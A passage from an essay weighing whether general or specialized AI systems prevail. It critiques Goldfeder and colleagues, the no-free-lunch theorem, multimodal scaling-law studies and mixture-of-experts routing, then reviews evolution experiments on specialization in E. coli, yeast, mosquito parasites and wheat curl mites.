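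Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that, because resources are limited, a system that spends its budget on a few tasks should beat one that spreads it over many. They add that competition eliminates companies and AI models that fall short in the domains that matter, just as it does animals. They conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. They don't say that generality is bad. Where a job needs breadth, they propose that engineers combine strong specialists, which is close to what Drexler proposed.

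The argument draws on ecology, the mathematical "no free lunch" theorem, interference between tasks that share a network, and the success of AlphaFold. The ecological support is weaker than it looks. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Futuyma and Moreno for the claim that organisms face persistent trade-offs, but later measurements show trade-offs in only some cases. Even for plant-eating insects, a classic case of specialization, biologists have been replacing simple genetic trade-offs with more complicated explanations. Goldfeder and colleagues also observe that a generalist never has the ideal combination of traits for any one environment. Even if that is true, the generalist on the quarter-circle in Levins' model does better overall than the specialists, although it is not the best design in either environment.

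The budget argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues imagine dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, so that each gets almost nothing. Suppose instead that each of ten tasks needs 8 units for a shared skill, such as reading, and 2 units for skills of its own. Ten specialists would need 100 units in total, while one generalist would need 28. If the tasks shared no skills, the generalist would also need 100. The argument works for unrelated tasks, but applying it requires evidence about which tasks are unrelated.

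Market competition doesn't necessarily favor narrow systems, because buyers may want one product that does many things tolerably well. Michaud and colleagues noted that developers who need a model for one domain now usually adapt a general one.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorem in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for the best item in a finite set by testing items one at a time. Any two such algorithms that never test the same item twice do equally well after the same number of tests, averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the items. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples.

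A small example shows why the learning version is true. Suppose a learner sees the labels of three items, each either yes or no, and has to guess the label of a fourth. Whatever the first three labels are, the fourth could be yes or no. If both possibilities count equally, a learner that follows the pattern in the first three labels is right half the time, the same as one that always bets against the pattern or one that flips a coin.

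The crucial step is counting every completion equally, which fills the average with tasks that nobody has. For example, suppose a rule takes twenty yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no. The facts can be combined in about a million ways, so there are about 2 to the power of a million possible rules. Programs of up to a thousand bits can express fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them. Almost all the rest are long lists of answers with no pattern, which no learner could predict from examples.

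Real tasks are a tiny and very unusual sample from this collection. Translation, driving and predicting protein shapes share some regularities. For example, a small change in the input usually makes a small change in the right answer, and complicated things consist of simpler parts that recur. A learner whose assumptions match these regularities can do well on many real tasks at once. As a result, it does worse than chance on other rules, most of which will never come up. The theorem therefore has little bearing on whether one system can be good at several related tasks.

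The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Averaged over all possible rules, a protein specialist does no better than a generalist or random guessing. The theorem shows that success requires assumptions that fit the problem. Goldfeder and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and it is a good objection to defining general intelligence as skill at every computable task. But hardly any safety proposals concern systems with that much skill, and a system that could do most of the work people do would be general enough to worry about.

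Goldfeder and colleagues make a related point about planning. Planning is intractable in the worst case, so an agent that handles fewer kinds of environment can avoid the hardest problems. But the difficulty depends more on the structure of the problems than on how many domains they span. Chess, for example, is a single domain, yet it is also intractable in the worst case on boards of arbitrary size.

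### AlphaFold and the missing comparison

AlphaFold is the best evidence for Goldfeder and colleagues' position. Its developers designed the network and chose the data for one scientific problem, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. Its successors have since taken on other kinds of molecule. AlphaFold shows that a focused effort can produce an outstanding specialist, but not that the focus was necessary, or that the same network would have got worse at proteins if it had also learned something else. To find out, someone would have to train a specialist and a broader system with equal budgets and similar care.

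*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares specialized and mixed training on answering questions about pictures. One model was trained on 100 billion tokens, the fragments into which developers cut training data, all from that task. Other models got only 20 billion tokens from the task, plus 80 billion of plain text, captioned images or unlabelled video. Every mixed model answered the questions better than the specialist. Mixed training also helped with predicting what a moving robot will see next, where 50 billion tokens of navigation data plus 50 billion of other material worked better than 100 billion of navigation data alone.

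LeCun is also a senior author of this study. Its results are evidence against the simplest argument for specialization, that a fixed budget does the most good when all of it goes to the target task. They don't refute the argument in general, because the models were fairly small and part of the effect may be that the specialists had little left to learn from more data of the same kind. The result could differ in a domain with plentiful and varied data of its own.

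Language training provides evidence of this trade-off. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making a 2-billion-parameter model for a single language: fine-tuning a model that has already learned many languages, and training from scratch on that language alone. The fine-tuned model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues don't explain why, and the crossing point probably depends on how well the multilingual model was trained. Still, the result suggests that breadth helps most when data or computation is limited, and that a pure specialist can perform better when there is enough of both.

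### A specialist that can learn anything useful

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of general intelligence. They define it as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills because, they say, a list of skills to test would never end.

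Such a system might be narrow at any given moment, but it could learn an enormous range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and they mainly object to calling it general. They argue that specializing in a wide range of tasks requires generic knowledge, which they recommend acquiring first by training on large amounts of unlabelled data and building models of how the world works.

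The disagreement with people who expect general AI is therefore partly about terminology, which matters less for safety than whether a system can learn new tasks quickly. If STEM AI could learn about people in an afternoon, for example, its initial lack of knowledge about them would not protect anyone for long. An argument that specialized systems will win is reassuring only if they are also slow to adapt to other tasks, but Goldfeder and colleagues hope they will adapt quickly.

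### Competition inside one network

Goldfeder and colleagues are on firmer ground with negative transfer. The mechanism is easy to see in the arithmetic of gradient descent. Let g₁ and g₂ be the slopes of the losses on two tasks with respect to the weights. A small step that lowers the loss on task 1 changes the weights by −ηg₁, and this changes the loss on task 2 by about

−η(g₁ · g₂)

If the two slopes point in broadly similar directions, their product is positive and both losses fall. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and improving at task 1 makes the network worse at task 2. Training on both tasks at once favors changes that help overall, but a small network may run out of such changes because it has too few weights to store what both tasks need. Researchers call this competition for capacity.

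Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure how this changes with size. They trained more than 250 models on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech, images and descriptions of molecules. For two kinds of data i and j in equal amounts, they fitted the formula

L(i, j) = ½[L(i) + L(j)] − C + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

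Here L(i) and L(j) are the losses of two separate models of the same size, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. C is the most that combining the two kinds of data can lower the loss, and the two fractions are how much competition between them raises it. The shared model is worse than the separate ones when the fractions add up to more than C, and better when they add up to less. Aghajanyan and colleagues called the point where the sum equals C the competition barrier.

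For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier would take the least compute with about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about that much data, and it crossed the barrier. Smaller models also learned less smoothly. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, progress on speech stopped for roughly 15,000 steps while the overall loss kept falling. In the formula, both fractions shrink towards zero as models and data grow, so a big enough model will always cross the barrier if C is positive. The successful test supports this for speech and text, but doesn't show that C is positive for every pair.

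More recent studies also find that size eases competition, but their estimates of how much competition there is to begin with differ. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that adding languages makes a model worse at each one, though the loss is smaller in larger models. To serve four times as many languages with no loss in any of them, a developer needs about 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the data, which multiply to about 3.8 times the computation. Four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the computation and 4 times the parameters. Sharing a network therefore saves little computation here, but it needs only about a third of the parameters, which matters to anyone who has to store and run the result.

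Languages have a lot in common, so text, images and sound ought to be a harder test. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained 268 models on these three, with between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters. They estimated an effective size for each kind of data, meaning how large the network in effect is for that kind once the others have taken their share:

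N_eff = N exp(c(1 − h))

where h is the fraction of training tokens of that kind and c is a fitted number. All three values of c came out negative: −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio. If a kind of data makes up a tenth of the training, text therefore keeps the use of about 66 per cent of the network, images 47 per cent and audio only 19 per cent.

In this formula, small and large models lose the same fraction, but the harm shrinks as the model grows. For audio, a tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the part of the loss that comes from limited capacity, including whatever competition has added to it. Khandelwal and colleagues checked the formula on three further runs, the largest with 12.6 billion parameters, and eight of nine predicted losses were within 2.6 per cent of the real ones. So this looks like a fitness set whose frontier moves outward as the network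 grows, although the tasks still compete.

Khandelwal and colleagues also found that kinds of data interfere with each other directly, apart from competing for capacity. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. Audio has almost no effect on text or images, but images harm audio badly. Text harms performance on image tasks overall, but when those tasks are separated, text helps a model describe images and hurts only its ability to generate them. Whether text and vision trade off therefore depends on what counts as a vision task, much as the breadth of Colwell and Futuyma's soil mites depended on where the ecologist put the plots.

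Tong and colleagues concluded, more optimistically, that competition between text and vision results from particular design choices. In their experiments, training on video as well as text did not make the model worse at text and may have helped slightly. Adding captioned images did some harm, which they attribute mainly to the captions being written in a different style from ordinary web pages. At their largest training budget for a conventional network, the combined model was slightly better at predicting text than a text-only model and at generating images than an image-only one.

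The two studies prepared images very differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. Khandelwal and colleagues turned each image into a string of symbols and had the network predict the next one. Tong and colleagues passed images through a separate network that had already learned to recognize their contents, so the main network had less to learn. If that is the reason, some of the competition moved into the separate network rather than disappearing.

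Making a model larger does not ease every kind of competition between skills. Tong and colleagues found that, as computing budgets grow, the best share of extra computation to put into more training data, rather than a larger model, is higher for vision than for language. In a conventional network, which has one size for both tasks, the gap in data needs widens with scale. The required ratio of vision data to text is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. Developers would have to give vision too little data or put more computation into language than they should. These figures are extrapolated a long way from small experiments, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

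### Routing tasks to expert sub-networks

Most of the competition between tasks arises because every input passes through the same weights. A mixture-of-experts network avoids part of this. In some layers, it replaces one large block of weights with many smaller blocks, called experts, and adds a router trained with the rest of the network. For each token, the router scores every expert, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The other experts don't process that token, and training on it barely changes them. Two tasks that use different experts can therefore improve without overwriting each other's weights in those layers, although they still share the rest of the network.

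Routing also lets a model gain capacity with little extra computation. One of Tong and colleagues' models has 13.5 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion for any given token. When they raised the number of experts from 32 to 1,008 and kept 16 active each time, the model got better at both text and images with no increase in computation per token, so the frontier, in Levins' terms, moved outward.

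Tong and colleagues also compared routing with simpler ways of separating the two kinds of data. Giving text and images separate blocks of weights instead of a shared one lowered text perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 15.9 to 15.1. It also slightly improved image generation. Changing how the model represents images left perplexity about the same. Learned routing then lowered perplexity to 12.5 and improved the images further, though some of that gain must come from the much larger total number of parameters. Routing also narrowed the gap between how much data text and vision need, by about half on their measure. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) arrived at a similar design, finding that text and images helped each other when they shared the layers that relate tokens to one another but had separate blocks for processing each token.

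Goldfeder and colleagues see routing as evidence that generality has limits, since these models look general but do their best work through specialists inside. Their argument would be most convincing if the experts reliably divided the work by domain, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Tong and colleagues' model, this division arose on its own. Most experts handled mainly text, while those for images or for both were more common in the later layers. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar split in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that handles text and images, where text made up no more than 5 per cent of the work of 462 experts. But Khandelwal and colleagues found no such division in their models, and suspect that audio lost so much capacity because all three kinds of data went through the same experts.

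The number of experts may account for the difference. Khandelwal and colleagues gave the router 16 to choose from. Tong and colleagues gave it 256 smaller ones, and found in their tests that many small experts worked much better than a few large ones. Nobody seems to have varied the number of experts while measuring both the division of labour and the loss of capacity, so this remains a guess.

Either way, an expert inside such a network is not a narrow system in the sense that the safety proposals require. It has no task of its own that a user could request, it depends on layers shared with every other expert, and people use the network as a whole. When routing is good, specialization among the experts lets a developer add a second domain while losing less skill in the first. This weakens the economic pressure that Drexler relied on.

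## What adapting to one environment does to performance in others

An organism can also become a specialist without any trade-off. Fish that live in dark caves for many generations often go blind, and there are two possible explanations. Eyes may be harmful in a cave because they are easily injured and infected, so fish with smaller eyes leave more offspring. Or eyes may make no difference in the dark, so selection no longer removes the mutations that damage them. Cooper (2014) points out in *The Origins of Specialization* that it is hard to tell afterwards which process caused the blindness.

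### Two routes to specialization

Pleiotropy means that one genetic change affects several traits, or performance in several environments. Biologists call it antagonistic when a mutation raises fitness in the organism's own environment but lowers it in others, so selection for the gain also spreads the loss. In mutation accumulation, the mutations that lower fitness in other environments have no effect in the organism's own. They spread by chance or by hitchhiking, which means sharing a genome with a beneficial mutation.

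Harmful pleiotropy should cause most of its losses early, when a population is adapting fastest. Separate populations should also tend to lose the same abilities, if they adapt through the same useful mutations. Mutation accumulation should damage unused abilities more or less at random and at a steady pace. Population genetics gives that pace. In a population of N bacteria with u neutral mutations per genome per generation, Nu new neutral mutations appear each generation. Each has a chance of 1/N of eventually spreading to the whole population, so the number that will do so is

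Nu × 1/N = u

The rate of decay depends only on the mutation rate, because population size cancels out. The gut bacterium *E. coli* normally acquires about one mutation per thousand generations, so a population would pick up at most about 20 neutral mutations in 20,000 generations. Some lineages lose part of their DNA repair and then mutate about a hundred times as fast, which would give them up to 2,000.

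High-mutation lineages therefore help separate the two explanations. If mutation accumulation causes most specialization, these lineages should lose unused abilities much faster than others. If harmful pleiotropy causes most of it, they should lose those abilities about as fast as other lineages, provided they also acquire useful mutations about as fast.

### Twelve populations on glucose

The longest test of these ideas began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. The bacteria grow in flasks with a small amount of glucose, the only food there that the ancestor could use. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations. Frozen samples let biologists compare the bacteria directly with their ancestors. After 20,000 generations, fitness on glucose had risen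 by about 70 per cent.

Over their first 2,000 generations, the bacterial populations in Lenski's glucose experiment gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it. One well-studied descendant showed 171 relative gains and 32 losses in a test of respiration on many foods. Vaughn Cooper, then a graduate student in Lenski's laboratory, had wondered whether the populations had become glucose specialists, and a colleague thought it obvious that they would have discarded whatever they didn't use. But bacteria that live on glucose alone still have to build all their own components, and some of the reactions involved also help to break down other foods.

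Later samples looked worse. Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, a dissertation supervised by Lenski, followed the populations to 20,000 generations using plates with a different food in each well and a dye that reacts when cells respire. The bacteria came to respire well on fewer foods, although they seldom lost the ability to use a food completely. Most of the decline came early, and separate populations tended to lose the same functions. Three populations had evolved high mutation rates earlier in the experiment, but their range of foods was not significantly narrower than the others'. Cooper and Lenski concluded that harmful pleiotropy was the main cause of the decline.

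The loss of ribose use shows how the two routes can combine. All twelve populations lost the ability to use this sugar within 2,000 generations. Cooper found that a mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes caused deletions there at an extremely high rate. Bacteria with such a deletion grew slightly better on glucose, so selection favoured them. The deletions probably spread partly because some of these bacteria also carried more useful mutations.

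### Measuring growth directly

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs*, repeated the respiration tests and again found broad declines. But they also found a decline on glucose, the one food on which the bacteria had certainly improved. The test also failed to distinguish the one population that had evolved to eat citrate, a chemical in the medium that the others can't use as food. The evolved bacteria had apparently become worse at reacting with the dye, regardless of the food.

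Leiby and Marx therefore measured how fast the bacteria grew in shaken liquid, a much closer match to conditions in the flasks. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the cells respired but did not grow. Even among the combinations where the two tests agreed on whether the bacteria could use the food, respiration accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in growth rate.

The growth measurements reversed the earlier result. At 20,000 generations, growth on other foods had sped up in 165 cases and slowed or stopped in 99. By 50,000 generations there were 119 gains and 167 losses, and the losses were concentrated in the high-mutation lineages:

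| Generations | Lineages | Strains | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | High-mutation | 4 | 47 | 41 |
| 20,000 | Others | 8 | 118 | 58 |
| 50,000 | High-mutation | 7 | 39 | 115 |
| 50,000 | Others | 6 | 80 | 52 |

Among lineages with a normal mutation rate, gains made up 67 per cent of the changes at 20,000 generations and 61 per cent at 50,000. Among high-mutation lineages, the share of gains fell from 53 to 25 per cent over the same period. Leiby and Marx mostly chose foods on which the respiration tests had found consistent losses, so if anything, their sample probably exaggerates the narrowing.

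Five of the seven high-mutation strains had become worse on almost every other food. The two exceptions have plausible explanations. One acquired its high mutation rate late. The other feeds partly on the remains of dead cells in its flask, so selection still maintains its ability to use a mixed diet.

Leiby and Marx also looked for direct signs of decay. Random mutations often make proteins less stable, and cooler conditions can compensate, so if decay had caused the losses, high-mutation strains should do better at lower temperatures. Compared with the ancestor, they did better at 30°C than at 37°C in 98 cases and worse in 37 cases, even though they had spent 50,000 generations at 37°C. The other strains split almost evenly. Cooling also restored some growth in 35 of the 61 cases where a high-mutation strain had stopped growing on a food, compared with 6 of 23 for the other strains. High-mutation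 strains from generation 20,000 were no more sensitive to warmth than the rest, so the faulty DNA repair did not itself cause the sensitivity.

None of this rules out pleiotropy, in which mutations that help in one environment do harm in others. Populations that adapted through different mutations would suffer different side effects, and the same mutation can have different side effects in different genomes. But neither possibility explains why the losses cluster in high-mutation lineages. Leiby and Marx accept that determining how much pleiotropy contributed would require engineering each mutation separately. Cooper has accepted that growth is the better measure and that both pleiotropy and mutation accumulation shaped the range of conditions in which the populations can grow, but still attributes the early losses mainly to pleiotropy. For example, all twelve populations came to grow worse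 at very high and very low temperatures, mostly within the first 2,000 generations, when very few neutral mutations could have spread.

Visher and Boots describe a separate experiment in which the relative importance of the two routes seemed to depend on the environment.

### Why unused abilities improved

Bacteria that had received only glucose for decades grew faster on many other foods. One reason is that pleiotropy, the effect of one mutation on several traits, can help as well as harm. The system that brings glucose into the cell also imports several other sugars, so a mutation that improves it can speed up growth on all of them. Other mutations suit the bacteria to life in the flask, whatever the food.

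The flasks also contain more than glucose. The bacteria use up the sugar within a few hours and spend the rest of the day among their own waste and the contents of dead cells. They excrete acetate, and by 20,000 generations their largest and most consistent gain on a food other than glucose was on acetate. Four strains from generation 50,000 could grow within two days on succinate, malate and aspartate, which take the ancestor more than four days. Leiby and Marx suspect that these compounds are in the flasks too. Citrate had been in the medium all along, but the population that evolved to eat it took more than 30,000 generations to do so. Some of the apparent side effects of adapting to glucose may therefore be direct adaptations to other, unintended food in the flasks.

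Leiby and Marx found that how similarly a cell processes a food to glucose did not predict whether the evolved bacteria became better or worse at using that food. They used a computer model of *E. coli* metabolism that covers 2,382 reactions to find which reactions the cell needs for the best growth on each food, then counted how many differed from those it needs for glucose. The count was still a meaningful measure, since it partly predicted how fast the ancestor grew on each food.

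They also estimated how much DNA the cell needs for each food but not for glucose, since damaging mutations can occur in more places when more DNA is unprotected. This amount didn't predict the size of the losses either, possibly because important mutations affected gene regulation, which the model leaves out.

Mutations that help in one environment and harm in another may also be less common than the usual theory predicts. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, studied 80 single mutations in *E. coli* that arose under weak selection. About 46 per cent affected growth on more than one food, but only 11 per cent helped on one food and harmed on another. Among beneficial mutations, the figure was about 4 per cent. Evidently, a mutation that improves growth on one food often improves it on others, or at least does no harm.

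### How repeatable side effects are

Twelve populations are too few to show whether the same adaptation usually has the same side effects. Bakerlee, Phillips and colleagues (2021) analysed 153 populations of brewer's yeast in *Dynamics and variability in the pleiotropic effects of adaptation*. They grew each population for 1,000 generations in one of three environments: a rich medium, the same medium with acetic acid, or the same medium at 37°C. Every 200 generations they measured its fitness in all three, and also in salt and at 21°C.

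Specialization was rare. Most populations improved in most environments, although many became worse at 21°C. Populations with the same home environment developed similar profiles of strengths and weaknesses, so the side effects of adaptation were fairly repeatable on average. These profiles had largely settled by generation 600.

Individual populations were harder to predict, especially outside their home environment. Bakerlee and colleagues compared how much populations with the same history differed from one another in their home environment and in other environments. The populations differed significantly more in the other environment in 48 of 80 comparisons, and more at home in only six. Selection keeps populations' performance similar in the environment where it acts, but their performance in other environments can diverge.

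Adaptation's effects on fitness in other environments can also reverse over time. Fitness clearly changed direction between the first and second halves of the experiment in 102 of 612 cases in non-home environments, compared with 4 of 153 in home environments. In 72 of the 102, early gains turned into declines. An evaluator who stopped after 500 generations would have recorded the populations in those 72 cases as broadening and missed the later declines.

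Populations carry so many mutations by the end of a long experiment that it is hard to tell which mutation caused which effect. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of haploid and diploid populations*, ran shorter experiments so that they could trace effects to particular genes. They took yeast that had adapted to either of two antifungal drugs, or to a diet of glycerol and alcohol, and measured its fitness in up to ten environments. Most of the adapted yeast had also become fitter or less fit in environments other than the one it had adapted to, often by a large amount.

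Mutations in the same gene tended to have similar side effects, but there were exceptions. Three mutations in the gene *CSG2* all helped yeast survive the drug fluconazole. Two were neutral or beneficial in every other environment tested, while the third made the yeast grow worse at 37°C. Adapting to a demanding environment can therefore cause no measurable harm in others, though nobody can test every environment where harm might appear.

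### Side effects that are invisible at home

A mutation can change many things about a cell that barely matter in its current environment. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020), in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, developed a way to detect such changes without knowing what they are. They measured the fitness of 292 yeast mutants that had adapted to scarce glucose in 45 environments. Twenty-five of these were almost identical to the one the mutants had adapted to, with slightly more glucose or a different flask, for example. The other 20 were clearly different.

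The method assumes that each mutation shifts some number of hidden traits, and that each environment gives every trait a certain weight. If p₁ is a mutant's change in the first hidden trait and e₁ is the weight of that trait in some environment, the mutant's fitness there is

f = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

A computer finds the smallest set of traits that reproduces all the measurements, apart from noise. In an invented example, mutant A changes the first trait by 1 and leaves the second alone, while mutant B changes the first by 1 and the second by −2. If the weights at home are 1 and 0.01, their fitnesses are 1 and 0.98, and a biologist could hardly tell the mutants apart. If the weights in salty water are 0.2 and 1, their fitnesses there are 0.2 and −1.8, so mutant A still has a small advantage over its ancestor, but mutant B is much less fit than the ancestor.

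Kinsler and colleagues found something very similar in real yeast. Eight hidden traits accounted for fitness in conditions close to those the yeast had evolved in, and the three smallest together added only about 1 per cent to the variation explained. When the yeast waited six days for fresh food, the same three traits accounted for 45 per cent of the variation the model could explain. Mutations that disable either *PDE2* or *GPB2*, two genes in the same signalling pathway, gave similar advantages in the original environment, but only the *PDE2* mutants did badly in high salt.

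The fittest common mutants in the environment where they evolved had lost the gene *IRA1*. They seem not to switch to storing carbohydrate when glucose runs low, which gives them a head start when more arrives. They did much worse than the ancestor in heavy salt and during long periods without food, but selection for quick growth with regular feeding could not act against those weaknesses.

In principle, more of a mutation's side effects could matter as the environment becomes less like the one the organism adapted to. Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 4,000 yeast mutants in *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments*. They used three basic environments, in which the yeast received fresh food every day, every two days, or every two days with added salt, and made about 20 small variations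 on each. If more side effects mattered in less familiar environments, the researchers should have needed more hidden traits to describe a set of mutants there.

Three or four traits were enough to describe the main groups of mutants in each basic environment, whether or not the mutants had evolved there, but the traits that mattered changed with the environment. When Ghosh and colleagues gave new weights to the traits found in one environment to predict fitness in another, the predictions partly worked, which suggests that the environments share some important traits but not all. One trait that hardly mattered with daily feeding explained nearly 20 per cent of the variation in fitness in salt. Ghosh and colleagues compare this to a shortage of nutrients, where only a few things limit growth at any time and those limits change with the environment.

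This makes side effects more predictable than the *E. coli* results suggested, but finding the weights for a new environment requires measuring at least some of the mutants there. Udekwu and Marx (2026), in *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, call the method partly "retrodiction" because the traits come from a statistical analysis of existing results. Their commentary (Marx also co-wrote the *E. coli* growth study) points out that the yeast mutants all carried early mutations with large benefits. Surveys of *E. coli* mutants with all sorts of genes disabled have found about a hundred distinct patterns of effects across environments, so few traits seem to matter in the yeast probably because there are few ways to gain a large advantage quickly.

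### From broad to modular improvement

If early mutations are unusual, the side effects of later ones may differ. *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast* (Kinsler, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the first useful mutation in a lineage with the next. The researchers moved the yeast to fresh glucose every two days. After each transfer, the cells spent about four hours adjusting and 16 hours fermenting the glucose into alcohol, then lived on the alcohol by respiration until the next transfer. Fermentation and respiration use different machinery, and the researchers estimated each mutant's performance at both by comparing its fitness over cycles of different lengths.

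Eighty-five per cent of the first-step mutants improved at both fermentation and respiration. Kinsler and colleagues then started new populations from five of those mutants and let them adapt further under the same conditions. Only 35 per cent of the second-step mutants improved at both. Almost all the rest improved at respiration and became worse at fermentation, though none was significantly worse at fermentation than the original ancestor.

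The yeast could still have become better at fermenting. When the researchers shortened the cycle to one day, which mainly rewards fermentation, they found a mutant that fermented better than any from the longer cycles. The explanation seems to be how the cell controls fermentation and respiration. Most first-step mutations altered a signalling pathway that senses nutrients and adjusts many processes together, so one change could improve both phases. Few such mutations remained after the first step, and later ones mostly altered the machinery of respiration itself. A few lineages still became much better at both phases, but typically by collecting three or four mutations that each mainly improved one.

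Every two-day cycle included both fermentation and respiration, so selection acted on both. The 85 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that practice at one task improves another. The experiment shows how a system improves when several tasks all count towards its score. Early improvements came through shared controls, while later ones more often affected one task at a time.

Survival after the alcohol runs out is a better test of unselected performance, because yeast on the two-day cycle never reached that stage. Of 119 first-step mutants, 36 survived it worse than their ancestor and two survived it better. Second-step mutants were more varied, with 42 per cent worse than their parents and 25 per cent better. Among those that improved at both selected tasks, fermentation and respiration, 49 per cent became worse at surviving starvation and 6 per cent became better. Among the other second-step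 mutants, 39 per cent became worse and 36 per cent became better. Broad improvement on the selected tasks was therefore a poor predictor of improvement on the unselected one, and if anything predicted decline.

### What single-task selection does to breadth

How much the *E. coli* populations narrowed depends partly on the measure. In strains with a normal mutation rate, growth rates on different foods rose more often than they fell, which looks like broadening. Counting the foods each strain can grow on at all shows some narrowing. By 50,000 generations, the six normal strains had stopped growing in 23 of the 132 cases where the ancestor could grow, or about four of 22 foods per strain. The seven high-mutation strains had stopped in 61 of 154 cases, or about nine of 22 foods per strain. A few strains had also gained three or four foods that the ancestor could barely use. The typical normal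 strain therefore grew better on most of the foods it could still use, but it could use somewhat fewer of them.

Fifty thousand generations of selection on one food did little to make *E. coli* a strict specialist. Selection directly caused some losses, such as in the ability to use ribose and to grow at extreme temperatures, but it also improved many abilities that the experiment did not select for. Most of the later narrowing came from mutations that damaged abilities not under selection, and it was severe only in lineages with unusually high mutation rates. Lineages with normal DNA repair may well reach the same state, but at a hundredth of the mutation rate it could take them millions of generations.

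The strength of selection on the main task therefore does not reliably predict how narrow an organism will become. Narrowing depends more on whether the useful changes happen to harm other abilities, and on how quickly random mutations damage unused ones. This does not settle whether training a neural network causes comparable damage, because gradient descent does not change weights at random.

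## Varied environments and competition as causes of broadening

Most of the bacteria and yeast in these experiments lived under the same conditions throughout, so selection never acted directly on their performance under any others. In a varied environment, a second ability also affects fitness. Biologists therefore expect constant environments to produce specialists and varied ones to produce generalists. Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022), in *Effective specialist or jack of all trades*, cite several experiments that support this expectation, but report that most experiments on the question have been inconclusive. This is partly because environments can vary in several ways, and not all of them favour generalists.

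### Variation in time and in space

If a parasite can infect two kinds of mosquito, and the mosquitoes in its pond alternate between the two kinds from one generation to the next, every parasite lineage has to survive in both, and selection favours a generalist. If both kinds live in the pond at once, each can sustain a parasite that specializes in it, and generalists have a clear advantage only if parasites often move between the two.

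The speed of change also matters. If the pond holds one kind of mosquito for hundreds of generations before the other replaces it, the parasite has time to specialize in the first and then in the second, and selection never favours being good at both.

*Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* presents a mathematical model in which even fairly quick environmental changes can favour specialists. In a large population, many useful mutations compete at the same time, and a new one has to outgrow its rivals early. A mutation that helps in one environment and harms in the other gets extra early growth if it arises just before the environment that suits it. In the model, well-timed specialist mutations therefore spread more often than generalist mutations with the same average benefit.

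### Mosquito parasites, mites and yeast

Legros and Koella (2010), in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, kept a parasite of the yellow fever mosquito for 13 generations. They used four lines of mosquito, each descended from a single female. Some parasite populations stayed in one line, some were given an even mixture of all four, and some moved to a different line every generation. Parasites that had stayed in one line infected 73.7 per cent of mosquitoes from that line but only 53.5 per cent from the others, an average of 58.5 per cent across all four lines. Parasites from the mixture averaged 63.4 per cent and those that had changed lines averaged 63.6 per cent, though their slight advantage over the single-line parasites could be due to chance.

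This looks like a trade-off, but Legros and Koella could not rule out that the difference arose because the alternating parasites had less time to adapt, having spent only three or four generations in each line. They also couldn't tell whether the specialists had improved at home, got worse elsewhere or both, because the spores do not survive long storage and there were no ancestral parasites to compare with.

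Skoracka and colleagues ran a longer experiment on the wheat curl mite, a crop pest. They kept ten populations on wheat, ten on barley and ten that switched between the two every three weeks, or about three generations. The ancestors came from wheat. After 45 and 60 generations, they put mites from each population on various plants and counted the descendants two weeks later. The table shows their results as ratios, so 2 means that mites from the alternating populations left twice as many descendants.

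| Test plant | Generation | Alternating mites compared with barley mites | Alternating mites compared with wheat mites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 45 | 1.1 (no clear difference) | 0.54 |
| Wheat | 60 | 0.9 (no clear difference) | 0.58 |
| Barley | 45 | 1.2 (no clear difference) | 2.0 |
| Barley | 60 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| Smooth brome (new to all) | 45 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Rye (new to all) | 60 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

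The alternating mites' breadth came with a disadvantage on wheat and eventually on barley, where it appeared only between generations 45 and 60. Their advantage on brome and rye is more surprising, because none of the populations had been exposed to these plants during the experiment. Alternating between two hosts had made the mites better at using others. Skoracka and colleagues suggest that the mites may have evolved a general way of coping with plant defences, or may have kept a wider range of genetic variants, some of which happened to suit the new plants. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

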